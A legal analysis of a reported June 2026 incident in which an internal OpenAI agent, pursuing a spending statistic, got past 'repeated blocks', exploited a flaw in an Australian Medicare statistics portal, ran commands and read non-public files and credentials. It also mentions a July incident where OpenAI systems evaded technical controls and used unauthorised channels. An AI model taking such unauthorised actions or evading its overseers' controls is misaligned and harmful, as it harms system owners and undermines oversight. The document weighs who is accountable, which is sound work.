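# Who is legally responsible for the OpenAI agent's 2026 breach of Australian government systems

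## What the agent did and the legal ideas needed to judge it

In June 2026, an AI agent that the American company OpenAI was running internally entered an Australian government website without permission and read unpublished files. An AI agent is a program built on an AI model that pursues a set task by taking its own steps, such as browsing sites and running commands. The website was the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service ("the portal"). Services Australia, the federal agency that administers Medicare and other payments, uses it to publish aggregate figures about the country's public health insurance scheme.

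Nobody has produced evidence that an OpenAI employee told the agent to break in. This makes legal responsibility hard to assign, because prosecutors can charge people and companies with computer offences but not a program. When the news broke in September, Hall (2026) reported in *OpenAI's agent hacking Australia is a warning for governments everywhere* that no one had yet taken a case about this kind of autonomous hacking to court. Judging the breach therefore means applying general legal rules to facts on which the accounts differ in places.

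OpenAI holds the records of what its agent did, so most of what the public knows about the agent comes from the company. Services Australia holds the server and has been conducting a forensic investigation with help from the Australian Signals Directorate, the government's cyber intelligence agency. On 23 November 2026, Katy Gallagher, the minister responsible for Services Australia, tabled in Parliament almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that add times and some of the original wording.

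### From a research question to the portal

OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), posted on 28 September, explains that the company gives its models practice questions from a large collection covering many subjects, so that they learn to find and interpret public information. One question was about government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victorian communities. The models were supposed to answer from published statistics, but the agent had trouble finding the figure and, in OpenAI's words, "took actions that we had not authorised it to take". Gibson's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reproduces much of the post.

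The government described how the incident began a little differently. In the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026), held in New York, Anthony Albanese told reporters that OpenAI's research team had used an internal model to research public spending on medicines, which could suggest that staff wanted the answer. OpenAI described the question as an exercise, and it is possible that no employee had read it or thought about Australia before the agent started. The difference bears on who counts as having given the agent its task.

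According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), a timeline built from the tabled documents, the agent first tried and failed to reach non-public medical data at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, the federal body that compiles national health statistics. It then turned to the portal at around 4 to 5 am on Friday 19 June, Canberra time. That was late morning on 18 June in California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, so the Prime Minister's date of 18 June and the timeline's date of 19 June refer to the same event.

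Prime Minister Albanese said the agent met "repeated blocks" and found a way around them. He did not make clear whether those blocks were at the Institute, the portal or both. The agent got in through a weakness in the portal's public reporting interface, which let it run commands on the server without an account or password.

OpenAI did not notice the entry at the time, or at least did not act on it. The company reviewed its earlier runs only after its agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face in July. According to Information Age, the review covered billions of training and evaluation runs, and the security team had recorded the portal incident internally by 12 August, 54 days after the entry. OpenAI wrote to Services Australia on 10 September.

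### What the agent read and wrote

OpenAI has described the agent's activity on the server at least three times, and the descriptions do not match.

| Account | Read | Written | Credentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's email to Services Australia, 10 September, in Information Age | Portions of internal program files and settings; a list of files | One small test file, which the agent then read back | No evidence of access |
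| Albanese, 24 September, in the transcript from the Prime Minister of Australia | Public and non-public files | "Files", on an internal server | No mention |
| OpenAI's spokesperson, 24 September | Aggregate health statistics; internal file names | No mention | No mention |
| OpenAI's post, 28 September, in Gibson | Internal files, source code, technical system information, aggregate statistics | "Files" | Retrieved |

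The spokesperson's statement, which the American network carried in ABC News' *'Extreme concern'* (2026), is the narrowest of the company's versions and does not mention that the agent wrote to the server. The more serious conflict concerns credentials, meaning passwords, keys and other means of getting into a system. On 10 September OpenAI told Services Australia that its review had found no evidence that the model had accessed any. Eighteen days later it published a list of what the model had retrieved, which included credentials. The later statement is probably more reliable, because OpenAI had had more time to examine its records and had no reason to exaggerate the incident. Settings files often hold passwords, so OpenAI may have found the credentials by reading the same material more closely.

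Accounts also differ on whether the agent wrote one file or several. In the email, OpenAI mentioned a single small test file. Its post referred to files in the plural, as did Albanese, who was relying on advice from Services Australia. Nobody has reported that the agent deleted anything, and OpenAI said in the email that it had found no sign of deletion or continuing access.

Albanese said no personal information was believed to have been accessed "at this stage", and the available evidence showed no wider compromise of the Services Australia network. OpenAI said its review to date had found no evidence of access to anyone's medical records. Both statements are provisional because they reflect only what investigators had found by late September.

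Some press coverage described the data as more sensitive than Albanese did. The subheading of Hall's article in *Scientific American* describes the agent as accessing "health care records", although the article itself reports Albanese's statement that no personal information was exposed. *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) described the portal as containing private information, whereas Albanese had called its contents non-sensitive. The word "non-public" may have contributed to the confusion, because it also covers source code and server settings, which are not health records. The distinction between non-public and personal data matters legally because the main federal offence of unauthorised access depends on whether a system restricted access to the data, while privacy law depends on whether the data concerned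 identifiable people.

### Safeguards and the purpose of the run

OpenAI has said that the model was experimental, that it was not meant for public release, and that it ran "without the full set of safeguards" used in its public products. The company has not listed the missing safeguards, but its later changes suggest what some of them were. It added network restrictions, expanded its monitoring and blocked live internet access in these research environments, so models now work from stored copies of web pages. In a passage quoted by Smalley and Greig, it also said that its current monitoring would have detected the Australian activity and paged staff for urgent review. The June setup therefore appears to have had live internet access and, if OpenAI's assessment of its own system is right, to have lacked monitoring that could have alerted staff in this way.

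The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026) reports that a rogue model "bypassed safeguards" to reach the website. This is consistent with the other evidence if the safeguards were the portal's own, but it contradicts OpenAI's account if they were OpenAI's. The company has admitted something close to choosing to run the agent with fewer safeguards. That admission would help a lawyer prove carelessness much more than evidence that the agent bypassed OpenAI's safeguards, which would suggest that the company took precautions and they failed.

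It is still unclear whether this was a training run or an evaluation. In a training run, developers use the model's results to adjust it so that it does more of whatever scored well. In an evaluation, they measure what a finished or half-finished model can do. OpenAI's spokesperson first called it "an internal evaluation". The post refers to "internal training and evaluation" and says that such tasks train a model to find and analyse public information. *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* (Stanciuc, 2026) says it happened during training. The difference could matter because, if it was a training run, a lawyer would want to know whether the scoring rewarded an answer regardless of how the model obtained it, and whether anyone had considered what that might encourage.

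OpenAI has also changed its wording. In the post, it said its models accessed the sites in ways they were "not authorised to". When its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to a parliamentary committee on 6 October, the phrase was "not directed to", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026), which relied on a *Guardian* report. The later phrase describes the task the agent received, while the earlier one implies that limits existed. OpenAI has not made public whether it explicitly told the agent to stay out of restricted systems or merely expected that it would. Both phrases refer to OpenAI's own permission, but permission to enter the portal was for Services Australia to give.

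### Other Australian systems

On the day of Albanese's announcement, Hollingworth (2026) reported in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* that three other government systems may have been compromised. OpenAI named them four days later, and they were a mixed group.

At the New South Wales Bureau of Crime Statistics and Research, a model used a public crime map that supplies credentials to any visitor's browser. The system returned configuration details, logs and records of operational jobs. At the Victorian Department of Health, agents found an exposed access key, used it to query a reporting system, and took configuration details and aggregate survey statistics. OpenAI said it was unclear how much of this should have been accessible, because that depended on the agency's policies. At the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, agents tried and failed to get past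 access controls, and the material they did download appears to have been public. Smalley and Greig reported that OpenAI had considered this last incident too minor to meet its own test for disclosure.

Stanciuc wrote that the models accessed all four websites without permission. That is a fair summary of OpenAI's apology, but the conduct differed greatly between the sites. The portal is the only one where OpenAI concedes that a model ran commands on a government server. In New South Wales and Victoria, a defence lawyer could at least argue that the operator had left access open, and at the Institute the only suspect conduct was a failed attempt. In Information Age's timeline, a single agent failed at the Institute and moved on to the portal, while OpenAI wrote of "agents" and treated the two incidents separately.

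In the week before Kwon's appearance, OpenAI disclosed another incident, involving the New South Wales national parks and wildlife service. Bot Mutiny has also reported a notice from OpenAI about a sixth Australian government site. The portal case still has the most evidence and involves the most serious conduct, and any legal action would probably begin with it.

### Crimes, civil wrongs and standards of proof

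A crime is a wrong that the state punishes. The Commonwealth Director of Public Prosecutions normally prosecutes federal offences, and a court that convicts may impose a fine or a prison sentence. The victim does not control the prosecution or keep the fine. A civil wrong is a breach of a duty that one party owes to another. The injured party sues, usually for compensation, and may settle or drop the claim at any time.

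The same events can lead to both a civil suit and a prosecution. If the agent's entry forced Services Australia to pay for investigators and repairs, the Commonwealth could sue to recover that money, since the agency is part of the Commonwealth and not a separate corporation. A prosecution would be a separate proceeding, so OpenAI could still be charged after paying in full, and an acquittal would not prevent it from losing the suit. Parliament has also created an intermediate category, the civil penalty, which a regulator asks a court to impose under civil procedure. Australia's Privacy Act uses civil penalties. The law firm Sparke Helmore's *Autonomous AI and unauthorised access* identifies criminal law and privacy law as the areas to examine when AI accesses data without permission. Privacy law has little relevance here unless investigators find that the agent reached personal information.

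Criminal and civil cases also require different levels of proof. A prosecutor must prove each element of a crime beyond reasonable doubt. A civil claimant must show that its version is more likely true than not (the balance of probabilities). Australian judges expect stronger evidence in civil cases when the allegation is grave.

Whether a court finds that the agent retrieved credentials could depend on the standard of proof. In a civil case, the claimant would rely on OpenAI's post of 28 September, and the judge could well find that this later statement, which is less favourable to the company, was probably right. In a criminal trial, the defence would produce OpenAI's email of 10 September, which reported no evidence of such access, and argue that the contradiction itself raises a reasonable doubt. The prosecutor would then need logs from the server or from OpenAI. The evidence of the entry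 itself is much stronger. OpenAI and the government both say that it happened and that the agent read non-public files, so a court would probably accept those facts on either standard if the evidence was admissible.

### Physical elements, fault elements and legal persons

Australia's federal computer offences are in the Criminal Code, the schedule to the Criminal Code Act 1995. The Code divides every offence into physical elements and fault elements. A physical element is conduct, a circumstance in which it happens, or a result of it. In an offence of unauthorised access, a person must access the data or cause it to be accessed, and the lack of permission is a circumstance. If the offence concerns changing data, the new file on the portal's server could be the result.

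A fault element is the state of mind, or the degree of carelessness, that must accompany a physical element. The Code has four standard ones:

- Intention, in relation to conduct, means that the person meant to do the act.
- Knowledge means that the person was aware that a circumstance existed, or that a result would follow in the ordinary course of events.
- Recklessness means that the person was aware of a substantial risk and took it when, given what the person knew, taking it was unjustifiable.
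- Negligence means that the person fell so far short of reasonable care, and the risk was so high, that the conduct deserves criminal punishment.

If an offence specifies no fault element, the Code requires intention for conduct and recklessness for a circumstance or result. Criminal negligence is much harder to prove than civil negligence, for which an ordinary failure to take reasonable care can be enough if the other requirements are met.

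Nearly everything that OpenAI and the government have published concerns the physical elements of an offence. Much less is public about what people at OpenAI were thinking in June. A prosecutor could argue recklessness if someone there realised that a model with live internet access and reduced safeguards might break into somebody else's system. The intrusion at Hugging Face cannot prove this by itself, because it happened in July, after the agent had already been inside the portal. Evidence from earlier runs would be far more useful to a prosecutor.

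Everyday judgments of responsibility also differ from criminal ones on this point. Rajesh Veeraraghavan, an associate professor at Georgetown University, told Hall that OpenAI should be held responsible even if the "intent" may not be clear. That is a respectable argument for compensation, but to get a conviction a prosecutor would have to prove intent, unless the offence requires only a lesser fault element. OpenAI's apology does not supply that proof. The company conceded that the entry happened and should not have happened, but in the same post it denied having intended it.

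Only the state of mind of a legal person counts. A legal person is a human being or a body, such as a company, that can hold rights, be sued and be convicted. OpenAI's companies are legal persons, and so is each of its engineers and executives. Under the Code, a company can commit any federal offence. If the stated penalty is imprisonment, a court imposes a fine instead.

The agent is not a legal person. Albanese said that it "didn't accept no for an answer", and newspapers called it rogue, but a court could not treat the program's persistence as anyone's intention without evidence about a human being or a company. The word "agent" can also be misleading. In the law of agency, an agent is a legal person who acts on behalf of another, called the principal, and the principal is often legally responsible for what the agent does within its authority. A program has no legal personality, so it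 cannot enter that relationship, and lawyers cannot establish OpenAI's responsibility simply by calling it the principal. They have to identify a particular person or company and show what that person or company did to bring about the entry into the portal.

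## Identifying the possible defendants: developer, deployer and user

The candidates for blame in public discussion of the breach include the agent, the company that built the model, whoever deployed the agent, whoever gave it the task, individual staff and executives at OpenAI, and Services Australia, whose portal had a security flaw. A court could hold only some of them responsible, and the agent is the easiest to rule out.

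### Why nobody can sue or charge the agent

The agent owns nothing with which to pay damages or a fine, and it cannot be imprisoned. More basically, it is not a legal person, so it cannot owe a duty or commit an offence. Patrick (2026), in *Criminal bots. When AI goes rogue, who goes to jail?*, started from this point and asked who answers for a bot's criminal acts instead.

Parliament could make a program a legal person, as legislation already does for companies. But a company has assets to pay a fine and directors who can change how it behaves. Giving legal personality to a program with neither would mainly help its maker avoid blame.

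OpenAI cannot be charged as the agent's accomplice, because the agent is not a person. Under the Criminal Code, someone who helps or encourages a crime can be guilty as an accomplice only if another person actually committed the offence. A prosecutor would instead have to allege that OpenAI itself accessed the data or caused the access. Under the Code, a person causes unauthorised access if their conduct substantially contributes to it. Building the agent and running it with an internet connection very probably meets that test, but the prosecutor would still have to prove that OpenAI had the required state of mind.

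In civil law, the obvious comparison is with human agents and employees. *Agentic AI*, a guide for businesses that the law firm Mallesons published before the breach, explains that a principal is generally not liable for an agent who acts outside the authority that the principal gave or appeared to give. Similarly, an employer is generally not liable for a worker who goes off on "a frolic of their own". OpenAI's statement that the agent took unauthorised actions sounds like the same defence. According to Mallesons, however, AI agents are neither employees nor agents in the legal sense, because they are IT systems. The firm advised organisations to assume that they will be liable for what their AI agents do.

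That advice is prudent, but its reasoning both helps and hurts Services Australia. If the agent is not an employee, OpenAI cannot call the break-in a frolic. However, Services Australia also cannot rely on the rule that makes an employer pay for a worker's wrong even when the employer did nothing wrong itself, so the Commonwealth would probably have to prove that OpenAI was at fault.

Mallesons knew of no Australian case about liability for an AI agent and relied partly on a Canadian one. Air Canada had argued that it was not responsible for misleading statements by a chatbot on its website, and the Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia rejected the argument. The decision does not bind Australian courts, and its facts were quite different. A customer had relied on an answer from a chatbot that the airline provided to deal with customers, whereas Services Australia was not dealing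 with OpenAI at all. The decision is useful because the tribunal refused to let a company treat its own software as a separate party.

### How OpenAI came to hold all three roles

Several parties may be involved when an AI model causes damage. The developer built and trained the model and has seen how it behaves in tests. The deployer put the agent into operation, decided what it could access, and knows which systems it can connect to. The user gave it the task and knows what the task is for. Each may know something the others do not. If three separate parties fill these roles, each can argue that another party made the decisive mistake.

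OpenAI was the developer of the experimental model behind the agent. In Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026), Dana McKay, an associate dean at RMIT University's School of Computing Technologies, objected to the word "misaligned", which AI companies use for a model that behaves in ways its developers did not want. McKay called it "a bit disingenuous, because the models are programmed to overcome obstacles". Developers mostly train models rather than program their behaviour line by line, but the criticism still applies because a company that rewards a model for persistence has reason to expect it to persist when it reaches a barrier. This makes the risk easier to foresee, though it does not show that OpenAI wanted a break-in.

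OpenAI was also the deployer. It gave the agent live internet access and ran it without the full safeguards of its public products. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, told Information Age that an AI maker can prevent such hacks simply by taking the machine that runs the agent offline. OpenAI could reply that a model needs websites to learn how to find public information. But its models now practise on stored copies of web pages, which weakens that reply.

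Mallesons had also already warned businesses about this risk, saying that agents facing an obstacle will try workarounds, "sometimes even hacking their way around security measures". As one of the world's leading AI developers, OpenAI would find it hard to argue that it could not have known about a risk that a law firm was describing to its clients. The warning does not prove that particular people at OpenAI did know.

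The user is harder to identify. Normally it is the person who types a request, but OpenAI called the task a practice question, whereas Patrick, like Prime Minister Albanese, described it as research by the company's own team. The difference matters little for the company's liability, because on both accounts the task came from inside OpenAI. OpenAI has not said that an outside contractor wrote the question, and even if one did, the contractor did not give it to this agent. The difference could matter a lot for an individual, because a researcher who typed the question and watched the agent work would have much more to explain than one who loaded a file of thousands of questions and left the agent to run.

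On the known facts, OpenAI was the agent's developer, deployer and user. It therefore cannot blame a careless customer or a supplier's defective model, and the usual dispute over which firm in the supply chain is liable mostly does not arise.

The economist John Quiggin reached a similar conclusion in *We don't need to panic about AI* (2026) by comparing the breach with outages at the telephone companies Telstra and Optus that left many Australians unable to call the emergency number, Triple Zero. People blamed the companies, not their computers. Quiggin also recalled the 1960s excuse that "the computer made a mistake", which the public stopped accepting once it understood that people had supplied bad information or written bad programs.

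The comparison with Telstra and Optus is useful for identifying the defendant but less useful for establishing liability, because telephone companies have specific legal obligations to carry emergency calls, and in June 2026 Australia had no equivalent rule for companies running AI agents. Quiggin's headline calls for holding AI's "creators" accountable, whereas Telstra and Optus were at fault as operators. This difference does not matter here, but only because OpenAI both created and operated the agent.

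Some dispute over responsibility remains within the company. One team may have known how the model tended to behave, while another controlled its network access and a third chose the questions. Whether a prosecutor can combine what they knew depends on the rules of attribution, which determine when people's acts and states of mind count as a company's own. A charge must also name a particular company in the OpenAI group, so investigators would need to find out which one employed the researchers and ran the agent.

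### The Melbourne gym booking

A smaller incident in Melbourne in August 2026 shows what OpenAI's position would have been if other parties had been involved. An AI agent handling a gym booking reportedly used the booking system's programming interface to remove someone ahead of its user on a waiting list. The agent's user, its software supplier and the maker of its underlying model were separate parties. The model was reportedly Anthropic's Claude.

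If the user asked only for a booking, they can say that they never asked for another customer to be removed. The software supplier can say that the model chose that step. Anthropic can say that it controlled neither the booking system nor which actions the software let the agent take without asking. All three answers may be partly true.

In a civil case, the gym or the displaced customer may still have a remedy, because a claimant can sue several parties and a court can divide the loss between those it finds liable. A criminal case is harder to make because the prosecutor has to prove the required state of mind against a particular defendant, and the relevant knowledge may be divided among several parties. The user might not have known that the agent could alter someone else's booking, while Anthropic might never have heard of the gym.

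The user did benefit, however. Keeping the place after learning how the agent had obtained it could count against the user in a dispute with the gym, but it would not mean the user had criminal intent when the agent obtained it.

Choosing a defendant is harder in the gym's case than in the Medicare breach, although much less was at stake. The gym would have to work out what each party controlled before deciding whom to pursue, whereas Services Australia can start with OpenAI.

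### The same intrusion in three settings

The versions below show why these roles matter by putting different people behind the same intrusion. In each, an agent enters the portal through the same weakness, reads the same files and writes one test file. The second and third versions are invented.

| Setting | Developer | Deployer | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's internal agent receives a practice question | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI |
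| A consulting firm's agent, built on an OpenAI model, receives an ordinary research question | OpenAI | Consulting firm | The firm's analyst |
| The same consulting firm's agent receives an instruction to break in | OpenAI | Consulting firm | The firm's analyst |

In the first version, OpenAI is the only company that is a possible defendant. A civil claimant would not have to choose between firms, but would still need to prove a duty, a failure to take care and a loss that the law compensates. Criminal liability is undecided because it depends on what people at OpenAI intended or knew.

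In the second version, a criminal charge against the analyst would probably fail, because the analyst wanted a published figure and had no reason to expect an intrusion. The consulting firm is the natural defendant in a civil claim, since it decided what the agent could access and whether anyone would monitor it. A criminal charge against the firm would depend on whether it knew that such agents sometimes break into systems and ran one anyway.

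OpenAI would be a less direct defendant. The case against it would be stronger if its tests had shown that the model tended to break into systems and it had sold the model without a warning. A contract might require OpenAI to cover some of the consulting firm's losses, or the reverse. That would settle how the two companies divide the cost, but it could not remove Services Australia's claim, because Services Australia never signed the contract.

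A small change in the product would shift responsibility towards OpenAI. If OpenAI had hosted the agent and configured its internet access, OpenAI would have been the deployer as well as the developer, and the analyst would have done little more than ask a question.

In the third version, the analyst is the primary defendant. An instruction to break in is strong evidence of intention, and using an agent to carry it out is no more a defence than using a password-cracking program. If the agent had tried and failed, the prosecutor could consider charging the analyst with attempt. The consulting firm could also be liable if it authorised the instruction or encouraged that kind of work. It would have a better defence if the analyst had acted alone and against its rules.

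OpenAI would not become the analyst's accomplice merely by supplying a general-purpose model, because the prosecutor would need to prove that OpenAI meant to help with an offence. A civil claimant could still ask why the model carried out the analyst's request, particularly if OpenAI knew that its safeguards against such requests were poor.

The criminal case is therefore clearest in the third version, where a person plainly wanted the break-in. The actual events match the first version, in which it is easy to identify the company but hard to identify any guilty intention.

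### Individual staff and executives

Walsh wanted action against individuals as well as the company, telling Information Age that "the officers of this company need to be held accountable." Information Age asked whether chief executives such as OpenAI's Sam Altman should be held responsible when their AI goes rogue.

An executive is not guilty of a company's computer offence merely because they were in charge. A prosecutor would have to prove that the executive personally committed the offence, with the state of mind it requires, or knowingly took part in someone else's. Executives should perhaps still be held responsible as a matter of ethics or corporate governance.

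The people worth investigating are those who approved live internet access, decided which safeguards to leave off, chose the practice questions, or knew of similar behaviour in earlier runs and let the work continue. They may all be different people. OpenAI has not named them, and there is no public evidence that Altman knew about this run before the agent entered the portal. Jason Kwon apologised on the company's behalf in October, and that was not an admission of personal involvement in June. On the present evidence, a charge against any named individual would fail. Internal messages could change that, especially if they show that someone had warned that a model might break into outside systems.

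A plaintiff could in principle bring a civil suit against an employee, but this would usually make little sense. The employer has far more money, and suing a junior engineer would not help show that the company's system of supervision was deficient.

### Services Australia and the flaw in its portal

*OpenAI's Australian Medicare Breach* (2026), by the security company Netragard, rejects the idea of a rogue AI and blames both the victim, Services Australia, for weak security and OpenAI for a "sloppy harness". A harness is the software around a model that gives it tools and limits what it can do with them. Netragard sells penetration testing, in which specialists attack a client's systems to find weaknesses, so it has a commercial interest in blaming weak security. However, Services Australia's own cybersecurity team confirmed on 15 September, with the help of penetration testers, that there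 was a security flaw, according to the timeline in Information Age.

Poor security at Services Australia would not by itself give OpenAI a defence to a criminal charge. However, the main access offence applies only to data restricted by an access control system, so it may not cover data that was left entirely open. In a civil case, OpenAI could argue that the Commonwealth contributed to its own loss and should recover less.

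Services Australia could become a defendant only if someone had a claim against it, and the most likely claimants would be people whose private information had been exposed. VicNews' *An OpenAI agent hacked Medicare. Will anyone be held responsible?* (2026), an article from The Conversation, links the public's shock to the health and medical data that Medicare manages for more than 27 million people. Those people would have had an obvious grievance if the agent had entered a patient database. But *When AI Agents Break In, Governments Shouldn't Be Stuck With the Cleanup* (Stone, 2026) emphasises that the statistics portal was an unrelated system. Services Australia still has questions to answer in Parliament, but unless investigators find that the agent reached personal information, no one has an evident claim against it.

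### The public argument over charging OpenAI

Most commentators in September and October 2026 wanted the company, not the software, to be held responsible. They disagreed about whether that was possible under existing criminal law.

Of the three experts whose views Information Age reported on the point, only Walsh called for a prosecution, although the headline said that experts thought OpenAI should be charged. Walsh described the company's cybersecurity as "woeful" and thought it could easily have prevented the hack. McKay took a milder position, arguing that leaving the hack "unchallenged" would "set a poor social precedent", and expected more attacks of this kind. McKay's argument doesn't depend on how much damage the agent did, which is important because the Deputy Prime Minister, Richard Marles, had called the incident "relatively minor", though unacceptable.

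Blaine Hattie, principal at Sutton Laurence King Lawyers, could not say whether anyone had committed an offence, but thought AI agents "a poor fit" for the offence of unauthorised access to restricted data. The prosecutor must prove the fault elements against the person or company that deployed the agent, and Hattie expected that to be very difficult when the agent had acted in ways its operator neither directed nor foresaw.

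Walsh and Hattie could both be right. Walsh described serious carelessness, which may be enough for a civil claim but is less than the intention or recklessness a prosecutor may have to prove.

*The assertion that the AI is an autonomous being is insane* (Lake, 2026) reported a more forceful argument from the United States, where a cybersecurity expert said companies should face criminal charges when their AI hacks. The expert is right that the law does not treat an AI as an independent being, but the argument faces the same difficulty, because ruling out the agent as a culprit does not prove that its company had a guilty mind. OpenAI was not the only firm with this problem. PBS News' *Hacks by autonomous AI agents raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (2026) traced the wider debate to disclosures by several leading technology companies. A week later, Johnson (2026), in *The legal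 questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, found experts and policymakers who wanted AI companies to face consequences, but warned that existing American law might offer no clear answer.

In *They can book trips and manage work projects* (2026), Simon Chesterman, a law professor at the National University of Singapore, distinguished delegation from loss of control. The law can deal with many of the mistakes that agents make while carrying out delegated tasks, but cases are harder when people no longer control the agent. His example was the July incident, in which OpenAI's systems evaded technical controls, collaborated through unauthorised channels and compromised other companies' systems, including Hugging Face's.

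The portal breach has features of both delegation and escape, but it looks more like badly supervised delegation. The agent was still working on the question OpenAI had given it, as in delegation, but it also took steps that OpenAI says it never authorised, and nobody stopped it. There is no public evidence that it had to defeat OpenAI's own controls to reach the portal, and OpenAI has admitted running it without the full set of those controls.

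In *Humans or robots?*, Taylor (2026) quotes Avinash Singh, principal lawyer at Astor Legal, as saying that no criminal offence covers harm that an AI causes "without human intent or negligence". Even if so, that does not settle this case, because nobody has yet established that OpenAI's staff were free of fault. Singh said that the government's proposed reforms would fill this gap in the law with a "failure to prevent" offence. The government also plans mandatory safety and security standards for frontier AI companies, with a new regulator to enforce them.

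Australia already has an offence of this type for foreign bribery. Since 2024, a company has been liable if an employee, contractor or other associate bribes a foreign official for its benefit, unless it proves it had adequate procedures to prevent this. A similar offence for AI would shift the argument from what OpenAI's staff intended to what precautions the company took. Singh questioned whether criminal law suits behaviour that a company may be unable to predict, and a defence of adequate precautions would be one answer to that concern. Australian parliaments rarely create crimes that apply to past conduct, so a prosecutor of the portal breach would almost certainly have to use the offences that existed in June 2026.

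## Checking the facts against Australia's computer offences

The seven federal computer offences are in Part 10.7 of the Code (Federal Register of Legislation, *Criminal Code Act 1995*, 2026). Section 478.1, which covers unauthorised access to, or modification of, restricted data, comes closest to what happened at the portal. Section 477.2 is also relevant because the agent wrote a file to the server.

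A court would apply the Code as it stood on the day of the entry, 19 June 2026 in Canberra. The Federal Register of Legislation dates that version from 14 March and the next from 30 June. Older guides to these offences can mislead. *Hackers, Fraudsters and Botnets*, an Australian parliamentary committee report on cybercrime, describes an earlier version of one offence that applied only if the conduct involved a Commonwealth computer or a telecommunications service, a condition that is not in the current text.

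### The elements of section 478.1

To convict OpenAI under section 478.1, a prosecutor would have to prove that:

1. OpenAI caused access to data, or a modification of data;
2. the access or modification was unauthorised;
3. the data was restricted;
4. OpenAI intended to cause the access or modification;
5. OpenAI knew that it was unauthorised.

The last two are fault elements, and special rules govern how to prove them against a company. Section 478.1 does not specify a fault element for whether the data was restricted, so the Code's default of recklessness probably applies. A prosecutor would then also have to show that the accused was aware of a substantial risk that the data was restricted.

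Access is easy to prove. Under the Code, it includes displaying data, outputting it in any other way, copying it to another place, and running a program. The definition sets no minimum amount of data, so the program files and settings that the agent read would be enough.

Modification includes an addition to data, so creating a test file probably counts too. But section 478.1 requires a modification of restricted data, and a defence lawyer could argue that adding a new file left the restricted data unchanged. A prosecutor would do better to base this charge on what the agent read.

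### Whether the data was restricted

Data is restricted if it is held in a computer and an access control system "associated with a function of the computer" restricts access to it. The Code does not define "access control system". Whether the data was restricted is the hardest physical element to judge, because the agent came in through a public interface without an account or password.

The defence argument is that if the server carried out any visitor's instructions, nothing restricted access to the files. Some descriptions of the offence support this argument. The parliamentary committee labelled section 478.1 "Hacking password protected data". New South Wales has a matching offence with the same definition, and Criminal Defence Lawyers Australia, a law firm, says the definition basically means information behind something like a login or password.

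Neither description is the law, and the statutory definition does not mention passwords. When Parliament was considering the offence in 2001, a post on the mailing list Information Security News quoted a description of the bill as covering data protected by "a password or other security feature". The words "other security feature" matter here because a web server that gives visitors finished reports but not its program files and settings is restricting access to those files, even if it requires no login.

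The Code also applies the test to data, not to the whole computer. Queensland's hacking offence instead depends on whether the computer itself is restricted. The extract in the state Crime and Corruption Commission's *Operation Impala Exhibit 11 Section 408E Criminal Code Computer hacking and misuse* defines a "restricted computer" as one that a person cannot enter or use without a device, a code or a particular sequence of electronic impulses, which the controller withholds from others. A public website would probably not meet that definition, since anybody can use it. Under the federal definition, the same server can hold both open statistics and restricted program files. That fits the government's account, which Coker (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, summarised as access to both public and non-public files.

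A prosecutor also does not have to prove that the agent broke through a security measure. The Council of Europe's cybercrime convention allows countries to limit the offence of illegal access to cases where the intruder infringed security measures. Section 478.1 requires that a control exist, but not that the intruder defeat it. The New South Wales offence shows the effect of this, since prosecutors commonly use it against bank staff, police and healthcare workers, according to Criminal Defence Lawyers Australia. Many of them would have had a working login and looked at records they had no right to see.

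The defence could reasonably reply that those cases involved a login that kept other people out, whereas the portal may have had no control at all on the route the agent took. The element therefore depends on whether the portal had a flawed control over those files or none, and the answer is in the server's configuration. Investigators would need to establish which requests the interface was designed to accept, whether the server was set to refuse ordinary visitors who asked for the program files, and whether the agent got around that refusal.

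The public evidence on this is thin. Services Australia confirmed a vulnerability, which suggests that the server did something its designers did not intend. That helps the prosecutor, although the vulnerability could also be that someone forgot to restrict something. The "repeated blocks" that Prime Minister Albanese mentioned would help more if they occurred at the portal rather than at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Open Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Breached Australian Government Medicare Portal, Accessed Non-Public Data* (2026) reports that the agent bypassed access controls on the portal itself, but this looks like a paraphrase of Albanese, who did not make this clear.

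Electronic Frontiers Australia, a civil liberties group, objected to this offence before it became law. Its *Commentary on the Cybercrime Bill 2001* blamed many security breaches on inadequate protection and faulty software, and compared the offence to charging someone who finds confidential information left in a public place. The definition of restricted data partly answers that objection, because the offence doesn't cover information with no access control. But it doesn't answer the complaint about bad security, because the Code doesn't require the control to be effective, so data behind a weak or faulty one is still restricted.

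On balance, the prosecutor has the better argument about the program files and settings, because ordinary visitors could not read them and the agent needed a flaw to do so. The argument fails for the published statistics, so a careful prosecutor would leave those out of the charge. But having the better argument is well short of proof beyond reasonable doubt, and this element is undecided without the server's configuration.

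The answer could differ at the other sites. The New South Wales crime map gave credentials to every visitor, so access to its data was arguably unrestricted. If the Victorian reporting system refused requests without the access key, its data was probably restricted even though the key was exposed.

### Whether the access was unauthorised

Under section 476.2, a person's access is unauthorised if that person "is not entitled to cause" it. Armstrong Legal, a law firm writing about the equivalent New South Wales provision, explains that "entitled" has its ordinary meaning and that courts generally look at the relevant policy documents. Those cases often involve employees, whose employers have written down which records they may open. For an outsider such as OpenAI, the comparable documents would be the portal's terms of use and any policy Services Australia has on security testing.

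Members of the public may request the portal's reports, but there is no sign that Services Australia allowed them to run commands on the server or read its source code. The agency has an email address where the public can report security weaknesses, which OpenAI used in September, but an invitation to report a weakness does not by itself entitle anyone to exploit it. Some organisations also permit limited testing by outsiders. OpenAI has not claimed any such permission, and its agent was looking for a spending figure, which is hard to describe as a security test.

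A court would be very unlikely to accept a defence argument that access is authorised whenever a server responds to a request. Intruders succeed by getting computers to respond, so the argument would make nearly every successful intrusion authorised.

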